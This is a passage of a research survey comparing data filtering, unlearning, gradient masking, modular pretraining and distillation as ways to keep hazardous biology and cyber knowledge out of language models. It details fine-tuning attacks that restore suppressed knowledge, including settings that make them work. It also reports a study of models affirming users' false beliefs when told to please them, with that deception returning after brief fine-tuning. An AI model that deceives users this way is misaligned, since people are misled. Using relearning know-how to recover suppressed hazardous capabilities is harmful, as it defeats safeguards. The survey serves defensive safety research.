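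In one task, a model learned during pretraining to count how often certain letters, mostly a, occur in a string. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. They call an extra step like this a wrapper. The model goes from computing f(x) to computing g(f(x)), where f counts the a's and g adds one.

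After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the model counted a's badly, but removing 5 to 15 of its neurons restored the ability. A simple classifier could still predict the number of a's from the model's activations.

Jain and colleagues then trained the model to count a's again. This took between 100 and 1,000 steps when pretraining had included plenty of practice with b, and about 3,000 when b had been rare. A control model that had learned to count b but not a needed about 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. Compared with the control, earlier learning saved at least three quarters of the steps when b had been common in pretraining, but only a third when it had been rare.

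They found a similar pattern in language models trained on short children's stories. They took models that could write plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, and then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the two fine-tuned models that began this retraining at the same rate as a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
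|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed at the higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed at the lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The percentages are noisy, but all six fine-tuned models were ahead of the control after 30 steps and after 300. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. It had fairly little to learn, because it could already write stories and a twist is more a storytelling technique than a body of facts.

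Jain and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, which is simpler than RMU or circuit breaking. However, Łucki and colleagues restored an RMU model's original score without changing its weights, which suggests that RMU also leaves the underlying capability intact. Gradient masking and distillation, which trains a fresh network to imitate the unlearned one, test the explanation more directly.

Even suppression during pretraining can be partly shallow. Glarou and Jaggi regularly trained their models against medical text and compared two ways of handling the optimiser's running records, which help set the size and direction of each weight update. In their 113-million-parameter model, sharing the records between ordinary training and suppression raised the loss on medical text by 10.99, compared with 0.47 for separate records. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps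 of fine-tuning. Both versions then took about 1.6 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone to reach parity.

### What the attacker's text has to supply

Another explanation concerns information. Let Y stand for the facts, θ for the weights before the attack, D for the attacker's text and θ′ for the weights afterwards. I again stands for mutual information. Then:

I(θ′; Y) ≤ I(θ; Y) + I(D; Y | θ)

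The last term is the information about the facts that the text adds to what the weights already hold. The inequality is true because fine-tuning computes the new weights from the old weights, the text, and random choices unrelated to the facts. If the model never learned the facts, the first term on the right is close to zero, and nearly all the information about them has to come from the text. In an unlearned model, the first term may be almost as large as it was before unlearning. If so, the text only has to push the weights in a direction that removes the block.

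Removing a block takes about the same effort however many facts it suppresses. This fits the finding by Dang and colleagues that five cybersecurity passages restored most of a model's biology score. Teaching the answers from scratch takes more information as the number of questions grows. Specifying one of four equally likely answers takes 2 bits, so the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio take about 2,500 bits, and the biology behind the answers takes far more. The argument also fits O'Brien and colleagues' guess that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as toxicity, since a few examples can specify a tendency.

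The inequality limits what a model can know after an attack, but not how quickly it learns. Research on how models store facts suggests that learning them is slow. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on invented biographies of up to 10 million people. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models could store about 2 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits. Even at 2 bits, a model the size of O'Brien and colleagues' could hold almost 14 billion bits, so limited capacity is unlikely to be the reason the attack is slow.

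An exposure is one appearance of a fact in the training data, and one pass through the data can include many. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a single pass through Wikipedia-style text might state the capital of the United States 1,000 times. A detail of virology might appear in only a few papers, and O'Brien and colleagues made just two passes through the papers in their attack. But Allen-Zhu and Li chose 1,000 exposures as their length of training, not as the minimum for learning a fact. The biographies they used were also random, so other knowledge couldn't help the models learn them.

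Teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning is harder than bringing out facts it already knows. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on facts, half of which it already knew. It learned the other half much more slowly, and once it had, it made up more false answers. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has.

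*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) suggests a reason. As a model learns about the people in its training data, it also becomes overconfident about people it has never read about. Fine-tuning on new people must first correct this overconfidence, which takes many steps. Meanwhile, the model quickly gets worse at recalling the people it learned about in pretraining, and mixing old examples into the new data only partly prevents this. An attacker who fine-tunes a filtered model may also face slow learning and damage to the model's existing knowledge, but neither study used filtered models.

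Chen and colleagues show how long the gap between relearning and first learning lasts. The table gives results from a longer version of their attack with mixed text about fictional authors, this time with 1-billion-parameter Llama models. The scores again measure how much of the forgotten material each model could reproduce. The never-taught model had learned only about the retained authors.

| Passes through the attack text | Never taught | RMU | NPO |
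|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 |

After ten passes, the never-taught model could reproduce less than the RMU model could after one, although both received the same text.

In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, though, training against medicine slowed later learning much more than leaving medicine out did. This difference is hard to explain by the amount of missing knowledge alone. The way a model organises its other knowledge may matter too, a question they leave to future work.

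### Does it matter how far the weights have moved?

Siddiqui and colleagues propose that unlearning is easy to undo because it leaves the weights close to where they started. They measured the distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θᵤ:

distance = ‖θᵤ − θ₀‖₂

The L2 distance between a model's weights before and after unlearning is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. In experiments on image classifiers, this distance was small for the methods that were easiest to reverse, including circuit breaking, and larger for methods that resisted better.

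They also blended the two networks, using the weights (1 − α)θ₀ + αθᵤ and raising α gradually from 0 to 1. Accuracy collapsed partway when they blended the original network with one retrained from scratch, but it did not collapse for many unlearned networks, which suggests that unlearning had only slightly adjusted the original solution.

Siddiqui and colleagues then deliberately moved the weights further from the original. One method added random noise to every weight, then repaired the damage by training on the retained pictures. Another directly rewarded distance from the original weights. Both made the forgotten pictures much harder to recover, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, the most resistant networks were the least accurate on ordinary test pictures.

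Chen and colleagues show that a language model's distance from the original can be a misleading measure of how much it has forgotten. They added random noise to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model until it was nearly as far from the original as a model unlearned with their own method. Its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%.

A model that was never taught the material can also be close to the original model and still resist the attack. The next table shows a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after one pass of the attack on fictional authors. Selective pruning deletes neurons that are more active on the forgotten material than on the rest.

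| Model | Distance from the original | Score before attack | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught | 5.3 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| RMU | 3.1 | 0.034 | 0.810 |
| Selective pruning | 191.8 | 0.217 | 0.507 |

The never-taught model is close to the original because both started from the same pretrained Llama and differ only in which authors they learned about. Distance between their weights therefore can't explain why the withheld knowledge takes longer to restore. It doesn't explain this for filtered models trained from scratch either, because two models trained on the same full data from different random starting weights would also be far apart, yet both would know biology. Distance may still help to show how thoroughly a developer has altered a particular model.

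### Which weights have changed

Chen and colleagues argue that it matters more which weights unlearning changes. Their argument starts from a single layer, which computes each output yᵢ by multiplying its inputs xⱼ by weights and adding the results:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

During fine-tuning, the gradient shows how a small change in a weight would affect the loss L:

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂yᵢ) · xⱼ

If the input xⱼ is zero for all the fine-tuning text, the gradient is zero, so training on that text does not change the weight. Suppose unlearning changes the weights attached to an input that is active on forgotten material but not on retained material. Fine-tuning on retained text will not reverse that change.

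They turn this into a score that needs no attack. For each weight, they calculate its importance to the forget domain, F, and to the retain domain, R. Here fⱼ and rⱼ are the typical sizes of the input xⱼ on forget-domain and retain-domain text, and D contains the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights:

Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · fⱼ/rⱼ and Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · rⱼ/fⱼ

score = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

The cosine measures how closely two patterns match, regardless of their overall size. A high score means unlearning mainly changed the weights that matter for the forgotten material.

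Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between this score and the amount recovered was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. A correlation of −1 would mean a higher score always went with less recovery. Without the models made by Chen and colleagues' own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. Versions of the score that measured importance with gradients instead of activations predicted recovery less well.

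The score mainly separates methods that change a few chosen weights from those, such as RMU, that make many small changes. It does not rank similar methods precisely. The argument behind it is weaker when the attacker has text from the forget domain, because that text activates the same inputs again. Chen and colleagues measured the correlations in that situation, so the score may work partly for reasons the argument doesn't cover.

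Even when the changes are well placed, a model that has unlearned material resists the attack less than one that never learned it. Chen and colleagues used the same principle to choose which weights to delete from the 1-billion-parameter model. Before the attack, the pruned model reproduced about as little of the forgotten material as the never-taught model. After ten passes, it scored 0.752, twice the never-taught model's score, and its general ability was also clearly lower.

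Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look at activations instead of weights. They divided the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into independent directions and ranked them by how much the activations vary along each. Unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the most variation, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change in direction k that an attack reverses:

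share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

Here σₖ² is the variance along direction k, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. By the time an attack has reversed 90% of the change in one direction, it has reversed only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation treats the model as roughly linear and assumes that the attacker's text has the same main directions as the forgotten text.

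Xiao and colleagues tested this by making RMU work on the directions with less variation. This change alone lowered post-attack accuracy on cybersecurity questions only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Combined with an existing technique that removes the main directions from the weight updates, it lowered accuracy from 50.5% to 43.3%. Their explanation for how quickly unlearning is reversed may be partly right, but they did not test whether it also explains why models learn new facts slowly.

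### How the optimiser can hide the difference

A weak attack can make an unlearned model look as durable as one that never learned the material. Chen and colleagues attacked their 1-billion-parameter models with several optimisers at the same learning rate. With plain gradient descent, the score of the model unlearned with RMU stayed at 0.035, and the never-taught model's score stayed at about 0.06. With Adagrad, which adapts the step size for each weight, the RMU model rose to 0.597 while the never-taught model reached only 0.083.

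Plain gradient descent makes each update proportional to the gradient, so at this learning rate the steps were probably too small to undo anything. Chen and colleagues did not try a higher rate, which might have worked. The learning rate mattered just as much with AdamW, another adaptive optimiser. Doubling it from 0.000005 to 0.00001 raised the RMU model's score after the attack from 0.047 to 0.461. At 0.0001 the score fell to 0.134 because the attack had damaged the model.

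### What makes new knowledge easier to learn

Withholding data helps little if the model can work out the missing material from the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a network never trained on typical pictures of aeroplanes still classified them almost perfectly, because it had learned from other pictures what aeroplanes look like. Their main tests therefore used unusual pictures.

Related material can also help a model learn more from the attacker's text. When Siddiqui and colleagues added some of the unusual aeroplanes to the fine-tuning data, the network originally trained without any of them got slightly better at recognising the others. When the unusual pictures came from all ten classes, adding some of them did not help with the rest. Virology is probably more like the aeroplanes, because its facts share mechanisms with each other and with the general biology that filtering is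 meant to keep. Nobody has measured how much this speeds up an attack on a filtered model.

Model size also affects how much fine-tuning it takes to restore filtered knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites research showing that models with 7 billion parameters acquire facts considerably more effectively than models with 1 billion. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, larger models needed slightly less fine-tuning to undo filtering, even though they had to match stronger baselines. Filtering's advantage over unlearning may still increase with model size, since Rathi and Radford found that the unlearning method RMU weakened faster as models grew.

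## Can knowledge be removed as durably as it can be withheld?

Knowledge can be removed from small models as durably as it can be withheld, but so far only when the developer deletes the weights that held it or trains a largely new network. Deleting the weights requires planning before pretraining starts, and training a new network takes most of the compute of another pretraining run. Methods that only adjust a finished model have become harder to reverse, but tests so far have not shown that they are as durable as filtering.

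### Storing a subject in weights that can be deleted

Selective gradient masking steers what a model learns about one subject into a small set of reserved weights, which the developer deletes after training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues used it to remove biology from their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model. In each layer, they reserved for biology one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons, which process each token separately. The training rules depend on how a classifier has labelled the text.

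| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved ones | Only the ordinary ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rule for other subjects trains the model to work without the reserved weights, all of which the developer sets to zero when training ends. The unlabelled group is for text the classifier is unsure about. In the Wikipedia test, it contained a randomly chosen 90% of the articles outside biology.

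An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to bring the masked model back to parity, the same number as for the strictly filtered model. The masked model also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment. On these subjects, it predicted text as well as an unfiltered model trained with 38% less compute. The strictly filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 67% less compute, and the weakly filtered model as well as one trained with 7% less.

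Compared with an unfiltered model, masking carried a penalty on general knowledge of 5% or 6% of training compute (the paper gives both figures). Both filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general articles, because the compute saved on biology went to other subjects. The gain was equivalent to 10% more compute for the weak filter and 15% for the strict one. A developer who chooses masking over filtering therefore gives up the equivalent of more than 6% of training compute on general knowledge.

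However, masking only did as well as the weak filter when compared with filtered models of equal general ability. The masked model at first relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered one, so the deletion had probably left some biology knowledge that was easy to recover.

### What happens to mislabelled text

Masking has its clearest advantage when the classifier misses hazardous text. A filtered model trains on a missed document as it would on any other. A masked model also trains on it, but much of what it learns ends up in the reserved weights and is lost when those weights are removed.

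Shilov and colleagues measured this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had trained on 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio between these numbers leakage:

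leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Leakage is 100% by definition for a filter, but with masking it stayed below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Leakage was probably low because training on the labelled stories concentrated Spanish in the reserved weights, so unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those weights too. Gradient measurements supported this explanation.

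If the classifier catches everything, masking has no advantage over filtering. Spanish is an easy case because it shares few words with English, whereas virology shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of biology. Leakage measures how well the model predicts Spanish immediately after the deletion, so it doesn't show how quickly the model would relearn the language.

Selective masking is a variant of gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024 as a general way to control which weights each piece of training text can change. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that their original version blocked the error signal partway through the network, which also disturbed the updates to weights that should have trained normally and let some information from the forget domain reach weights that the developer would keep. On Wikipedia, a model trained this way performed about as well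 as the weakly filtered model had after a fifth of its training. Selective masking computes all the updates normally and then discards the unwanted ones.

### A separate module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add new neurons for each restricted subject instead of reserving existing ones. Every layer gets one small module per subject, alongside a large shared block. The output of a layer is:

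output = E₁(h) + m₂·E₂(h) + … + m_N·E_N(h)

Here h is the input, E₁ is the shared block, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if off. When the model trains on virology, the shared block and the virology module are both on. Training always updates the module, but updates the shared weights only with a probability the developer sets (0.5 in the main experiment).

The purpose is to serve different users from one model. A company could switch the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. With filtering, the company would have to train a separate model for each combination of subjects. Before releasing a model's weights openly, the developer would have to delete the modules, because anyone who has them can switch them back on.

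The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from a subject that had been withheld or removed, making up to 200 passes through the text and keeping the best result. The model with deleted modules resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtered models. Fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to make its predictions as uncertain as possible on text from the subject to be removed.

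They give exact figures for a smaller test, with 26-million-parameter models trained on children's stories. Four of the 48 story themes were restricted. The scores are compute ratios, so a score of 0.8 means that the model predicts stories on the restricted themes as well as an unfiltered model did after 80% of its training.

| Method | Unrestricted themes | Restricted themes, before attack | Restricted themes, after attack |
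|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Deleted modules | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Withheld adapters | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The researchers trained a base model only on unrestricted stories and taught each restricted theme to a separate LoRA adapter, which they then withheld. This amounts to filtering the base model's training data. The base model also did worse on unrestricted themes, so its low scores on restricted ones don't show that it was more secure. Stories on different themes share most of their language, so even the filtered model had little left to learn.

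Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models resisted the attack better, and the modular models stayed close to the filtered ones at every size. But the attack always used half a million tokens, which was about a fifth of the virology text available to the smallest model and about 0.2% of that available to the largest. They point out that this alone should produce some improvement. They also did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes, and they describe the attacker as limited.

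Like masking, modules helped when labels were missing. With half the labels removed from the data for 400-million-parameter models, the compute ratio on restricted subjects was 0.60 after the modules were deleted, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Both ratios were measured before any attack.

### Training a new network to imitate an unlearned one

Masking and modules are no use to a developer whose model is already finished. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, start from such a model, suppress the forget domain with ordinary unlearning, and then train a second network to imitate the result. This kind of imitation, called distillation, is already a common way to make smaller and cheaper models. At each token, the second network (the student) tries to reduce its divergence from the unlearned model (the teacher):

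divergence = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for the next token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The student trains on unlabelled pretraining text, including text from the forget domain, but the teacher's predictions on that text carry little information about the subject. The student therefore learns what the teacher still does well without copying the weights that stored the suppressed knowledge.

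In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then suppressed its Korean. In another, they made a 300-million-parameter model unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. They then fine-tuned each model for 500 steps to recover the suppressed ability, using ten different learning rates, and plotted the highest recovery at each step. The unlearned models regained the ability quickly. Students distilled from them regained it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A student's durability depended on its teacher. RMU damaged the arithmetic model badly, leaving it 62% accurate at addition and subtraction compared with 80% for MaxEnt, and the RMU student was less durable.

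A student that starts from random weights needs a whole new training run. To save compute, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ_student = (1 − α)·θ_teacher + α·β·N

N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, and β sets its strength. The important number is α. At 0 the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and at 1 nothing of the teacher's weights remains. The full procedure, which they call UNDO, has three steps:

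1. Suppress the forget domain with an existing unlearning method.
2. Shrink the weights and add noise, as in the formula.
3. Distil until the student recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain domain, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

More damage made the student more durable, but repairing it took more compute. For Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, and durability rose roughly in step with compute. For arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 to make a real difference. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels on only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

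The compute saving is probably smaller than that, because Lee and colleagues counted training steps, and each distillation step also requires a prediction from the teacher. This adds about a third to the compute per step, so 60% to 80% of the steps would take roughly 80% to 107% of the compute, in addition to the original pretraining. UNDO is therefore useful for repairing an existing model, or for a developer who was going to distil the model anyway and would need little extra compute. Someone about to train a new model would use less compute by filtering, provided they can label the data.

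The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, with α = 0.25 and no noise. It made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant across seven kinds of attack on WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions. But MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other robust unlearning methods achieved a similar balance between durability and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used in pretraining.

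### Unlearning that is meant to resist relearning

Other groups are trying to make unlearning durable without a new network. Xiao and colleagues do this by leaving alone the directions in which a model's activations vary most, because fine-tuning reverses changes there most easily. They first record the activations on forget-domain text and find the average activation and the main directions of variation, v₁, v₂ and so on. With v₀ as the direction of the average, they remove these components before calculating the unlearning loss:

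P(h) = h − Σ ⟨h, vₖ⟩·vₖ

The brackets measure how far the activation h extends along each direction. For biology, eight directions were removed in total. The unlearning loss acts on the minor components that remain.

The method worked best when combined with two other techniques, MLP Breaking and CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations). MLP Breaking resembles circuit breaking but acts on the output of each layer's neurons. CIR removes common directions from the weight updates. The next table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model under Deeb and Roger's attack, which tests the model on questions left out of the fine-tuning.

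| Method | MMLU | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 64.0% | not tested |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| With minor components | 60.3% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| With CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| With CIR and minor components | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

A score of 26.4% is close to guessing, and the model lost almost none of its general ability. Earlier unlearning methods did far worse under the same kind of attack. Most of the improvement came from CIR. The minor components made a bigger difference on cybersecurity, where they lowered the score after the attack from 37.2% to 31.6%.

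The model may still contain the biology knowledge. Deeb and Roger warned that a method could defeat their test by hiding each fact separately. Xiao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that minor components work in much this way, because they hold details specific to each example, which training on other examples cannot restore. An attacker with text on the facts they want might do much better. The main results also include no model trained on filtered data, so they don't show how the method compares with withholding the knowledge.

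Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to prepare a model for a fine-tuning attack, though they were removing a behaviour rather than knowledge. Two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1, affirmed a user's false belief when instructed to please the user, but otherwise answered correctly. Training them to answer as they would without that instruction almost eliminated the behaviour, but ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive examples brought it back. On held-out questions, the rate of false answers rose from 1.1% to 65.2% for QwQ and from 4.9% to 82.5% for R1.

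The attack-aware version resembles TAR. It simulates 16 steps of the attack at every training step, so each step takes ten times as much compute. After the same ten-example attack, the deception rates were only 4.0% for QwQ and 10.7% for R1. With 25 examples, the protection failed on QwQ. An attack at three times the simulated learning rate raised the rate to 49.5% for R1 and to 72.9% for QwQ, which returned QwQ to its original level.

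The hardened models also made less use of legitimate context, such as harmless instructions in their prompts. The hardening targeted a behaviour rather than knowledge, so these numbers are weak evidence of how long hazardous knowledge would stay suppressed. The failure at a higher learning rate is more generally relevant, since Qi and colleagues also defeated TAR by changing the training settings.

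### Is durability only a matter of what remains in the weights?

The success of deletion and distillation suggests that durability depends on whether the information remains in the weights, not on whether the model ever read the text. Lee and colleagues tested this almost directly. They trained a model on English alone and called it the oracle, because it behaves as a perfectly unlearned model should. They then trained both the bilingual model and a randomly initialized network to copy the oracle's predictions on English and Korean text, until each was nearly indistinguishable from the oracle.

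Although the three models now behaved alike, fine-tuning restored Korean much faster in the formerly bilingual model. The network that had started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. Both imitators had read the same Korean text while copying, so the difference came from the weights they started with. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern. An unlearning method can therefore produce exactly the right behaviour and still be easy to reverse.

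Roland and colleagues provide a second test by varying how often restricted stories changed the shared weights. After the attack, the compute ratio was 0.78 when the stories never changed those weights and 0.97 when they always did, although the models were trained on the same kinds of stories. Most of this gap already existed before the attack, when the ratios were 0.69 and 0.89. The experiment therefore shows that knowledge survives deletion if it has spread to the shared weights, but it is not evidence of hidden knowledge that only fine-tuning reveals.

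Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though, because Glarou and Jaggi's models withstood fine-tuning much longer when medicine was actively suppressed during pretraining than when it was only filtered out. The claim is also hard to test on ordinary unlearning in large models. Researchers usually infer how much information the weights still hold from how fast the knowledge returns, but that speed is what the claim is meant to explain. Starting from random weights avoids this circularity, but Lee and colleagues did so only with models of up to 300 million parameters. The papers on masking, modules and distillation share an author, Alex Cloud, who introduced gradient routing, so they don't come from fully independent groups.

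## Does it matter at which stage of training the data is left out?

The stage probably matters a great deal. Filtering can keep a model from learning a subject only if the model hasn't already been trained on it, and any later stage of training can reintroduce what an earlier filter removed. But none of the main filtering studies filtered one stage, left the others unfiltered, and then measured how quickly fine-tuning restored hazardous knowledge.

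### Where hazardous knowledge can enter

Pretraining is the largest source of flagged documents because it uses the most text. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list flagged 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents (roughly 34.5 million) and 9.36% of the 89 million annealing documents (about 8.3 million). Annealing supplied about a fifth of the flagged documents with only an eleventh of the training tokens, although its documents were shorter on average. Half of the annealing text came from the web and almost a quarter from scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues used more science at this stage than OLMo 2, an open model with a similar recipe, because they wanted their unfiltered baseline to contain knowledge of the subject.

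Instruction tuning, a common part of post-training, can also involve a lot of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tuned their models on 2.15 million conversations, some about science, for a total of about 4 billion training tokens. If 8% of that text had been about biological threats, the models would have been trained on about as much text on that subject as the *Deep Ignorance* models were during the attack.

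General chat data doesn't seem to restore a filtered subject by itself. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford chat-trained their largest models and then asked them common health questions. The model trained with token removal was correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no separate instruction tuning, so they provide no evidence on this stage.

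In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. A score conveys few facts, so this stage probably teaches a model to use what it knows more than it teaches new facts. But a model that looks things up while solving laboratory problems could also learn what it reads. The Chinese company Moonshot filters its environments (the tasks and the software that runs and scores them) as well as its training data. The main filtering studies did not include reinforcement learning, so its effect on a filtered model is unknown.

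Developers also train models on text written by other models, which can reintroduce a filtered subject in a new form. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful web pages that a Llama model had rewritten to add warnings but keep the useful facts. They wanted their models to know about these subjects, but the same rewriting would undermine a filter meant to keep that knowledge out of a model.

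A developer can run synthetic text through the filter, but distillation is harder to check because the student also learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Lee and colleagues distilled from teachers that had undergone unlearning, so their results don't show how much virology a student would learn from an unfiltered teacher if the training text contained none.

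### Two filters at two stages

O'Brien and colleagues trained four models with different combinations of a strict and a lenient filter across the two stages of training. The strict filter used only the keyword list, while the lenient one also used the classifier to keep low-risk documents. The table gives scores before any attack. The "strong filter" model from the main experiments used the strict filter at both stages, and the "weak filter" model used the strict filter first and then the lenient one.

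| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Annealing documents removed | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict | Strict | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strict | Lenient | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 4.96% | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Lenient | Strict | 9.36% | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

Some of these scores differ by up to 0.7 points from those O'Brien and colleagues report elsewhere for the same models. The strict filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and the lenient filter removed fewer.

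The choice of filter made little difference to the models' biothreat knowledge. The four multiple-choice scores are within three points of each other, as are the four cloze scores, and differences of that size could be due to chance. Switching the annealing filter from strict to lenient lowered the multiple-choice score by about 1.5 points but raised the cloze score by 0.5 to 2.3 points.

The annealing filter had a clearer effect on general knowledge. With the same pretraining filter, the lenient annealing filter raised the MMLU score by 0.7 to 1.6 points. One reason may be that O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents it removed with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved, so the models trained on more harmless science. In their blog post, they say their most effective setup was the strict filter in pretraining followed by the lenient one in annealing.

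O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned only two of these four models on biothreat papers. One had strict filters at both stages, and the other had a lenient annealing filter. Both still scored below the unfiltered baseline after this training. It is unclear whether the second model's pretraining filter was strict or lenient, because their description of the experiment contradicts their list of released models. Either way, both models had filters at both stages, so we can't tell from these results how much of the resistance came from each filter. They also released a model with a far more lenient filter, which removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents, but they left it out of the comparison.

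### Timing experiments on knowledge

Rathi and Radford tried starting their loss masking partway through pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi report that this delay weakened the suppression of medical knowledge. This is expected, because the model is trained to predict medical text until the masking begins. The result does not show how much faster fine-tuning would restore the knowledge when masking starts late.

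Glarou and Jaggi tested how the timing of active suppression affects resistance to fine-tuning, but they filtered the data throughout pretraining. They began active suppression, which meant training the model against medical text, at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%. When they started later, they spaced the suppression steps more closely, so every model of a given size went through about the same number. The table shows how much fine-tuning each model needed to reach parity, as a multiple of what a model with filtering alone needed.

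| Parameters | From the start | After 20% | After 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 224 million | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| 521 million | 13.5 | not tested | 16.0 |

Starting suppression after 60% of training gave the most resistance at every model size, but also did the most damage to biology, the subject closest to medicine. The shorter interval alone doesn't explain the extra resistance, because using it from the beginning in the smallest model did not have the same effect. In the 521-million-parameter model, suppressing from the beginning retained about 85% of the resistance with less damage. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model may need to separate medicine from related subjects internally before training can suppress medicine selectively, and that larger models may reach this point sooner. Suppression added about 2% to the training compute regardless of when it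 began.

These results don't show that a developer can start filtering late, since all of these models were trained on filtered data from the beginning. Glarou and Jaggi came closer to testing this when they trained 113-million-parameter models on unfiltered data and began suppression after 60% of pretraining. An attacker then needed some fine-tuning to match an ordinary unfiltered model. Suppression on filtered data gave considerably more resistance for the same loss of general ability. They suspect that a larger model, trained on medical text while also being trained to suppress medical knowledge, might have enough capacity to keep that knowledge.

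Knowledge that a model learns early in training may also be harder to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) examines unlearning in two models that process both images and text. Knowledge from fine-tuning dropped sharply during the first pass of unlearning, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly. But the facts that researchers add by fine-tuning are often invented and unconnected to anything else, so the difference may come from the kind of fact instead of the timing.

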